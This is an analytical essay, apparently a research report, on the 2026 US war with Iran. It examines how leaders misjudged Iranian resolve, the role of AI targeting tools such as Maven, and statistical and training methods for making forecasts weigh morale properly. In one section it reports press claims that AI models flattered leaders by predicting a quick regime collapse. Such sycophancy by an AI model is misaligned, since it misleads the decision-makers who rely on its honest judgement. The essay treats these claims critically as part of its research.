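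There is some evidence that Iran became more willing to close the Strait of Hormuz once its leaders' survival was at stake. *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, recalls that Iran threatened the strait in late 2011 but backed down when President Barack Obama threatened a severe response. Dennis Ross, then an Obama adviser, concluded that Iran's leaders would not risk their own survival over the strait. In 2026 the opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump called for the government to fall. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, says this is why Iran closed the strait. In *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (2026), Bucy, another former CIA analyst, argues that the surviving leaders now see themselves as "dead men walking" whose only chance is to make the war costly. Bucy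 is inferring this from their behaviour, since their deliberations are secret.

Killing Khamenei would rank high on any list that sorts senior commanders by importance. Its effect on his successors would not appear there.

The figures that commanders used to show progress had a similar weakness. In March General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent, DefenseScoop reported. Launches can fall because launchers have been destroyed or because their owners are saving missiles for a long war. After six weeks of bombing, a confidential CIA assessment reportedly estimated that Iran still had more than three quarters of its mobile launchers and missile stocks. Cooper rejected the published numbers when senators asked about them, according to Medill, and said that Iran's arms industry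 had shrunk by 90 per cent. If the CIA was right, the destruction of launchers and missiles does not explain much of the fall in launches. A small number of attacks was also enough to frighten shipping companies away from the strait.

Like the body counts in Vietnam, the number of targets struck may have influenced leaders because it was large, precise and always rising. Feldstein's claim that leaders confused it with success is plausible, but no published record shows how much weight Trump or his advisers gave the number.

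### What leaders heard before the war

People did forecast Iran's resolve before the war. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), also from The New York Times, describes a presentation that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave Trump on 11 February. US intelligence officials assessed it overnight. The table compares the Israeli case with the warnings that American officials gave Trump and his advisers that month.

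| Question | Israeli presentation | American officials | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could strikes kill the supreme leader? | Yes | Yes | He died on the first day |
| Would the government fall? | Likely, with help from protesters and perhaps Kurdish fighters | Unlikely, even if the leaders died | Khamenei's son replaced him |
| Would Iran close the Strait of Hormuz? | No, it would be too weak | Likely | Most traffic stopped within days |
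| Would Iran hit American interests in nearby countries? | Very unlikely | Likely | It struck bases, refineries and airports across the region |
| Could bombing end Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours? | Yes | Yes | Disputed, and attacks continued in November |

The American officials judged Iran's political endurance well. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, called the Israeli scenarios for regime change "farcical". The National Intelligence Council separately concluded that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, as Military Times (2026) reported ten days into the war. The weakest American estimate in the table is of what bombing could do to Iran's forces, which is easier to measure than political endurance.

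Most of these accounts rely on anonymous officials, and after a war goes badly, officials have reason to say they warned against it. The council's assessment is the best evidence because it leaked before anyone knew how long Iran would hold out.

Trump heard much of this and went ahead. He said regime change would be "their problem", so the forecast of political survival had little bearing on his decision. But he also assumed that Iran would give in before it could block the strait, which was a judgement about resolve. He seems to have based it on Iran's weak response to American strikes in June 2025. According to Ynet's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, he later asked aides repeatedly why Iran had not surrendered.

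The same report found that military presentations about "decisive" options carried more weight with Trump than the warnings did. Caine warned that the strait would be very hard to secure, and on other occasions noted that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs. Caine meant these as separate points, but Trump appeared to think that the supply of bombs cancelled out the difficulty of securing the strait.

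One misjudgment of Iran's resolve began with a wrong assumption about which weapons it would use. In 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said closing the Strait of Hormuz would be "economic suicide" for Iran, because analysts expected it to lay so many mines that its own tankers could not pass. Iran mostly used drones and missiles fired from the shore, and its oil kept moving for weeks, until the United States imposed a blockade in April. Closing the strait therefore took less willingness to suffer than Rubio supposed. A forecaster who measured Iran's resolve perfectly could have made the same error by overestimating the economic harm.

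Years before the war, American war games examined how Iran would respond to a major US attack. Participants told The New York Times that they repeatedly concluded Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz.

### Did AI predict a quick collapse?

*Costly reliance* (2026), a column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, claims that AI misled leaders. It says AI models run before the war predicted that the government would fall quickly, Iranians would take to the streets, and the strait would stay open. The column cites unnamed "news reports" and does not identify the models or who ran them. In a newsletter, Vadrot relays a similar claim from an article on a Saudi website.

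Those predictions closely match Netanyahu's presentation, so they could have reached the White House without AI. The column blames sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model would underrate Iran's resolve for a president who wanted war and overrate it for one who didn't. That would be a serious fault, but it would come from the model's deference to the user, not from the difficulty of measuring resolve.

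Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, also suspects sycophancy. His post *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, which he calls "a hot take", starts from a diplomat's remark that the United States had presumably used AI in its strategy. Marcus argues that language models lack the understanding of the world that strategy requires.

Models that people consulted on their own did not forecast an easy victory. After the war began, a writer asked Claude for a memo to the president using only material public by 26 February. The memo gave rapid political collapse a probability of 10 to 15 per cent and predicted that Iran would close the strait, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*. Hindsight may have affected that answer. A reader of Marcus's post reported asking the Chinese model DeepSeek just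 before the war and being told that the odds of installing an acceptable government were basically zero. These are single prompts, but the answers fit Li and colleagues' finding that models predicted fairly well whether Iran would retaliate and escalate.

### The case for the tools

Defenders say AI did the job it was given. Cooper said that it cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that it cut the time to get intelligence about threats into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called the war the first large-scale operation that AI had made "substantially more productive". Sankar's company sells the system and Cooper commanded the campaign. Nobody seriously disputes the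 gain in speed, but none of these claims is about whether Iran would give in.

Cooper also maintains that the campaign met its military objectives in under 40 days. He defines these as wrecking Iran's missiles, drones and navy, which are goals that suit a targeting system well. Two days before the war, Rubio had similarly told Trump that destroying the missile programme was achievable but that an uprising was not a reason to attack. Cooper's argument fails if the aim was to make Iran surrender, and Trump's question to his aides suggests that he expected a surrender.

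The tools also made or passed on errors in the task they were built for. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed, by O'Connor's count, 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Feldstein argues that the design favours approval when officers have about 70 seconds to review a target.

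### Planning tools that touch on strategy

Maven does more than list targets, which complicates Feldstein's account. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that its language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Palantir's documentation lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities. It also describes tools for analysing uploaded documents (Maven Threads), providing assistants supplied with an organisation's own information (Maven Agent Studio) and building functions that run on language models (Maven Logic). In a 2023 demonstration of a planned product, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions and received proposed courses of action.

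Nothing in the design of such a tool prevents an analyst from uploading reports of desertions and asking whether a garrison would hold. But CSIS's account of the documentation mentions neither morale nor legitimacy. The closest phrase is "adversary intent", which could mean where a column of trucks is heading or how much loss a government will accept. The list of capabilities is not exhaustive, so these omissions are weak evidence about what users do.

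Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude during the strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The simulations might have modelled an opponent's refusal to give up, or only aircraft and air defences. CSET distinguishes predictions that follow from physical laws, such as a missile's path, from predictions about human behaviour, for which it says accurate models do not exist. It also warns that decision aids without a clearly defined purpose can confuse their operators. An officer could ask the same assistant both kinds of question and get confident answers in the same style.

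### What classification hides

AI could have contributed to the misjudgement of Iran in several ways. Officials may never have asked an AI system whether Iran would hold out. They may have asked and received a poor answer, or received a good one and ignored it, as they ignored the intelligence agencies' warnings. Feldstein's account is the best supported, because it fits what Palantir and the Pentagon say the system is for. But neither the questions officers typed into Maven before 28 February nor its answers are public.

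Outsiders also don't know how the ranking by "strategic importance" works. It could take into account how a strike would affect Iranian resolve, or reflect only the target's military value. The AI's share of the 13,000 targets is unclear too. Feldstein says that AI assisted the strikes, but planners had prepared many targets in advance. Shanahan thinks it is fair to ask how much of Maven's work is AI and how much is ordinary software that combines data.

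If the Pentagon kept records of prompts, outputs and briefings, investigators with access to them could settle some of this. They could check whether anyone asked the AI systems about regime survival and whether the answer reached Trump. They would still struggle to show that a better answer would have changed the decision, because the human warnings had so little effect. By late November the Pentagon had not published even its inquiry into the Minab strike.

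## Correcting the bias through measurement and training

Better evidence about Iran's resolve would not have helped a targeting system that nobody had asked to assess resolve. None of the remedies researchers have tested solves that problem, because people have to decide which question to ask. The remedies apply to the later stages, where a factor can be lost in the data, in the model or in the way people use the result.

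### Rating an army more than once

The simplest remedy for bad data is to measure again. In the materiel-and-will example, a single rating of will has an error variance of 3. If three specialists rate an army's will and their errors are unrelated, the average of their ratings has an error variance of 1, and the forecast error falls from 0.60 to 0.43.

The gain from averaging depends on the raters' errors being unrelated. Suppose all three specialists rely on the same exile's account, which causes two thirds of the error variance. Averaging three ratings then lowers the forecast error only to 0.57, and averaging a hundred only to 0.55, so a panel that reads the same reports is little better than one person.

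Repeated ratings also show how noisy a single rating is. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, used hospital records of pregnant women in Australia whose blood pressure midwives took every 30 minutes. From the spread of four readings per woman, they estimated that 60 per cent of the variance in single readings came from real differences between women, a reliability of 0.6.

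### Correcting the weight

An analyst who knows the variance of a factor's measurement error can recover the factor's causal weight with regression calibration. This method multiplies the fitted weight by the variance of the reading, then divides the result by the part of that variance that is not error. If the model has other predictors, both variances must exclude what those predictors explain. For will, the calculation is 0.2 × 3.75 / 0.75 = 1, which is the true weight.

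Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) adds more noise to the readings, refits the model at each noise level and extrapolates the trend in the weight back to zero noise. Adding 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance lowers the weight on will from 0.20 to 0.14, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.08 respectively. A quadratic curve fitted to these points gives 0.34 at zero noise, about a third of the true weight.

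Nab and Groenwold found the same tendency when they simulated thousands of datasets. The median bias was 0.8 per cent for regression calibration and −19 per cent for SIMEX. In the hospital data, before correction, a 10-point rise in blood pressure went with a rise of 1.18 units in creatinine, a sign of poorer kidney function. Regression calibration raised this estimate to 2.04 and SIMEX raised it to 1.67. The calibrated estimate was also more uncertain, with an interval from 0.22 to 4.23.

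When the reading is mostly noise, the corrected weight is very sensitive to the assumed error variance. If the analyst thinks the error variance of the will reading is 2 instead of 3, calibration gives a weight of 0.43, and if the analyst thinks it is 3.5, the weight is 3. Specialists who share a source make this worse because their agreement makes the error variance look smaller than it is. In the example of the exile's account, the spread between ratings would suggest an error variance of 1, and the corrected weight would be only 0.27.

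An analyst who applies a corrected weight should also correct the reading. Suppose an army has materiel of 2 and a will reading of −2. Its equipment alone suggests a will of 1, which is 3 points above the reading. The reading should get a weight of only 0.2, so the best guess for will is 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. With causal weights of 1 on materiel and will, the forecast is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, the same as the uncorrected model's. Applying a weight of 1 to the raw reading of −2 gives a forecast of 0, which is too low on average because most armies with that reading have more will than it indicates.

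Correction therefore helps with decisions about pay or tanks, not with forecasts.

Analysts can also change how they take measurements after they adopt a model. Luijken and colleagues point out that once doctors know a predictor matters, they may measure it more carefully in patients they already suspect of being ill. Intelligence analysts might likewise search hardest for desertions in armies they already consider unreliable. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* proposes estimating beforehand how much accuracy a model will lose if its users measure a predictor less precisely.

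### Rewarding a language model for good forecasts

A language model has no single weight on morale that a statistician could correct, but researchers can train it on forecasts whose outcomes are known, which addresses losses in the model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) describes a typical procedure.

1. The researchers choose a question that has been settled, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before 1 March 2026. They give the model news from before a cutoff date, here 3 December 2025.
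2. The model reasons about the question and states a probability, eight separate times.
3. A program scores each answer with a proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest probabilities), such as the Brier score with its sign reversed.
4. The program subtracts the average score of the eight answers from each score.
5. It adjusts the model so that reasoning with an above-average score becomes more likely and the rest becomes less likely.

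The table shows four invented answers to the ceasefire question, supposing that the two sides signed nothing.

| Forecast of a ceasefire | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.0025 | +0.061 |
| 10% | −0.0100 | +0.054 |
| 20% | −0.0400 | +0.024 |
| 45% | −0.2025 | −0.139 |

Training on a single question pushes the model towards certainty, since the answer of 5 per cent scored highest. The model learns the right probability only over many questions. If events like this one happen 20 per cent of the time, always answering 20 per cent scores −0.160 on average, compared with −0.183 for always answering 5 per cent.

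A common training method also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which can ruin forecasts of rare events such as an army's collapse. Suppose a collapse has a 10 per cent chance, and the model answers 0 per cent once and 10 per cent once. If the army holds, the 0 per cent answer gets a reward 0.01 higher. If it collapses, the 10 per cent answer gets a reward 0.19 higher, so it is the better answer on average. Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps equal. The 0 per cent answer then does better on average, because the army holds nine times in ten, and the model learns to answer 0 per cent.

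Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3 per cent of their model's forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9 per cent were that extreme.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Every group that trained a model this way reported better forecasts. Mantic, an AI forecasting company, described its results in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained their model to do its own news searches and to forecast each event on several dates.

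| Study | Training questions | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 from the market Polymarket and 100,000 generated | 1,265 Polymarket questions, Brier score | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | About 10,000 | Metaculus questions, where higher is better | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 7,076 | 965 news questions, Brier score | 0.186 | 0.165 |
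| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | 1,028, on several dates each | 230 events, Brier score for several options | 0.731 | 0.626 |

The rows use different questions and scales, so only changes within a row are meaningful. In the first row, the trained model beat OpenAI's much larger o1, which scored 0.202, but not Polymarket's own prices, which scored 0.151. Part of the trained model's gain came from averaging seven answers. Mantic's model ended slightly ahead of the best general models available for its test.

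A model can score better without having learned to weigh evidence better. In the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues, 28.5 per cent of the test events happened. Training roughly halved the model's calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often events occurred. Its ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones improved much less, from 0.725 to 0.751 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trained models also gave low probabilities more often. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning that most proposed events don't happen, which requires no understanding of anyone's resolve. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for comparing this kind of training with a separate tool that only adjusts the probabilities.

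### What training can teach about resolve

Training on outcomes gives resolve the right predictive weight only if the available text contains information about it. Ye and colleagues prove that, under a proper scoring rule, a model loses accuracy either by missing available evidence or by drawing the wrong probability from the evidence it found. A model that avoids both errors gets the best possible score for the available text, but that score is still limited by what the text contains. If nobody has reported on a garrison's morale, even a perfectly trained model will rely on whatever else predicts whether garrisons hold.

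In Mantic's experiment, the model gained seven points from training when it had researched background and forecasting tools, but only three without them.

The news summaries for the ceasefire question contained evidence of resolve. Donald Trump said only a few points of disagreement remained, while Vladimir Putin said fighting would stop only if Ukrainian forces withdrew. A model trained on many such questions can learn how much weight to give a mediator's optimism relative to a combatant's demands.

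Training needs enough questions about factors like morale, however. Suppose 1 per cent of the 7,076 training questions, or about 70, ask whether a force will hold. Half include reports of low morale, and the true chance of collapse is 30 per cent with such reports and 15 per cent without. The margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 19 points, so morale reports could easily appear not to matter in the data.

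Researchers can generate many training questions from the news, but only about a limited number of wars. *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions generated from news made forecasts worse until the researchers selected the questions carefully. One war can supply a hundred questions about towns and dates, but their answers depend on many of the same facts. If each pair of answers has a correlation of 0.5, the hundred questions carry about as much information as two independent ones. A model trained mostly on Ukraine might learn that defenders hold, and one trained mostly on Afghanistan might learn the opposite.

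Repeating the same questions in training doesn't help either. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues showed their model each question only once, because models that see a question again after learning the outcome tend to memorise the answer. A better source of training data might be disputes that test resolve more often than wars do, such as strikes, sieges, sanctions and hostage talks, though whether lessons from a strike apply to a battalion is untested.

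### Models that already know how the war ended

Past wars are a poor source of extra questions because most models were trained on accounts of how those wars ended. A model that recalls the outcome gets a high reward without weighing resolve, morale or any other factor, so training strengthens recall.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate that leakage inflates scores most when the outcome surprised forecasters and the training text covered it heavily. Such cases matter most here, and the defence of Kyiv was one. The Metaculus crowd put the chance that Kyiv would fall at 69 per cent. If slight leakage moved a model from that forecast to half of it, the Brier score would drop by three quarters, from 0.48 to 0.12.

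Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events only partly works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to use only what people knew before 2023. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the accuracy gap between questions settled before the models' training ended and questions settled afterwards, but only 33 per cent in politics and geopolitics. The models' written reasoning usually didn't mention later events, so reading it would not reveal the problem.

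Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff is an unreliable way to tell whether it has already seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie tested five models on questions that none of them could have memorised, and four still looked contaminated. Models know more about the months just before their training ended, so their forecasts get worse with time even when no answers have leaked. They recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff date, or comparing the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers.

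Hindsight can also enter through the descriptions of the armies. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that models learn from accounts written after the event. A 2022 account of the Afghan army will stress its hollowness far more than one from 2020. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the choice of questions can leak the answer too, because few people would ask whether an obscure garrison mutinied unless it had.

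*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reports that some developers now train models only on text from before a fixed date. Researchers could test such a model on the Afghan or Ukrainian question without the outcome being in its training data, although the model the paper describes is small and would probably reason less well than current models.

### The same fact in numbers and in words

Outcome training might not remove a model's preference for numbers, because numbers in ordinary text often describe the better-measured facts. Researchers could remove it with pairs of training cases that differ only in format. One version would give the share of a brigade's soldiers who trust their officers as 62 per cent, and the other would give it as "somewhat more than half", with a key giving the exact figure so that the words carry as much information as the number. Both versions would have the same outcome,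 so the model would gain nothing by treating them differently. The researchers could also penalise the model by the squared gap between its two forecasts, which would be 0.04 for forecasts of 70 and 50 per cent.

Ordinary outcome training gives some grounds for optimism. *OpenForecaster* reports that it cut inconsistency between rephrased versions of a question by 33 per cent on one measure and 17 per cent on another, but inconsistency between a question and its opposite rose by 46 and 37 per cent. A model could therefore give steadier forecasts of whether a garrison will hold when the question is reworded, yet still put the chances of holding and of not holding at 60 per cent each. The paired cases should also include questions and their opposites.

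Prompts that seem likely to reduce bias can increase it. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether models judge better when they give several estimates and weight them. Asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 percentage points on probability problems and by 2.05 points on questions that described the same facts in different ways. It also widened the gap between the answers to those descriptions by 3.88 points. Using the weights in the average changed the errors by less than 0.07 points, so the arithmetic of weighting did not cause the increase. Asking the models for a brief worked calculation brought the error close to its minimum.

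In another of Jhang's experiments, changing the scale on which models answered made them copy figures from the prompt much less often, but their probabilities became less accurate. A test with paired cases therefore has to measure accuracy as well as the gap between formats, since a model that ignored morale altogether would have no gap.

No published study appears to have trained a model on such pairs. Even if such training worked, it would not change how a commander reads the model's output.

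### Bayesian networks and hybrids

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each one, so everyone who uses the model can see its assumptions about an army's will to fight and dispute specific numbers. Suppose analysts give an army a 60 per cent chance of having strong will, and think it will hold a city 90 per cent of the time if its will is strong and 30 per cent if its will is weak. The chance that it holds is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66 per cent. If wages go unpaid in 20 per cent of armies with strong will and 60 per cent of those with weak will, a report of unpaid wages lowers the chance of strong will to one third and the chance of holding to 50 per cent.

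*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) used 694,442 forecasts on 303 questions from the Good Judgment Project. The networks predicted outcomes better than logistic regression but worse than a weighted average of the crowd's forecasts. That average gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, and then pushed the result away from 50 per cent. The networks combined facts about the forecasts, such as how far each was from the consensus, and had no variable for resolve. The study therefore doesn't test a network that experts build around resolve.

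The winning average can make forecasts less accurate when a crowd misjudges resolve. Its formula turns the 69 per cent forecast that Kyiv would fall into 77 per cent, which raises the squared error from 0.48 to 0.59.

Hybrids of people and models address how readers interpret an aid's output. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In six datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, the method was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions.

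Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If two people judge each case separately and the AI breaks ties, the result is right 80.5 per cent of the time, against 78.4 per cent for a majority vote of three people. The advantage shrinks when the AI and the people make the same mistakes. An analyst who reads the AI's summary before forming a view of an army's morale will tend to repeat its omissions, so it helps to form that view first.

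When Mantic looked for the best combination of five forecasts, two came from the model it had trained, whose errors differed from those of the leading general models. A model trained specifically on resolve could therefore be useful when combined with others, even if it were not the best forecaster overall.

### When a correction makes things worse

Any remedy that gives more weight to an army's will in a forecast also gives more weight to errors in judging it. Suppose analysts overrate their own army's will by one point because they like its stories of past heroism. The forecast rises by 0.2 if the reading has a weight of 0.2, and by one point if the reading has been restored to its full causal weight of 1. Even at a weight of 0.2, overrating the will of every assessed army by about two points would make the forecasts worse than leaving will out.

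People tend to trust long explanations, which makes flattering stories hard to screen. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons forecasters gave for their predictions in a tournament. Readers rated longer explanations higher, with a correlation of 0.62 between length and rating, but length had almost no relation to accuracy. A language model then checked each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as comparison with past cases and oversimplification. Its scores had a correlation of 0.23 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, against 0.07 for the human ratings. The scores were better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones, so they could help flag persuasive but poorly reasoned accounts of an army's morale.

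Propaganda can mislead models as well as people. In the study of forecasts during the war with Iran, Li and colleagues found that models generally discounted Iranian threats of unlimited retaliation and expected attacks on military targets. Iran did hit American bases, but it also hit refineries and airports. The day before the war, some of the same models had given too much weight to reports of diplomatic progress. The researchers deliberately kept syndicated and repeated stories in the news they supplied, as a real system might. A model can therefore treat one government statement carried by 50 outlets as 50 pieces of evidence.

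An analyst can allow for deception in a Bayesian network. For example, if opponents plant false reports of unpaid wages, such reports might appear for 50 per cent of armies with strong will instead of 20 per cent. A report of unpaid wages would then lower the estimated chance that the army holds the city only slightly, from 66 per cent to 63. The analyst has to guess how often the other side lies, but the guess is written in the network's probability table, where colleagues can challenge it.

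A new index of will would also give governments and armies a reason to manipulate it, as Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulable data implies. An army that wants to lure an attacker could, for example, stage desertions. No published study appears to have tested how quickly such manipulation would begin. Indicators that are hard to fake, such as years of regular pay or past treatment of minorities, should hold up better than surveys and speeches. Keeping the formula secret, as the Defense Intelligence Agency has done with its method, also makes the index harder to manipulate but limits outside scrutiny.
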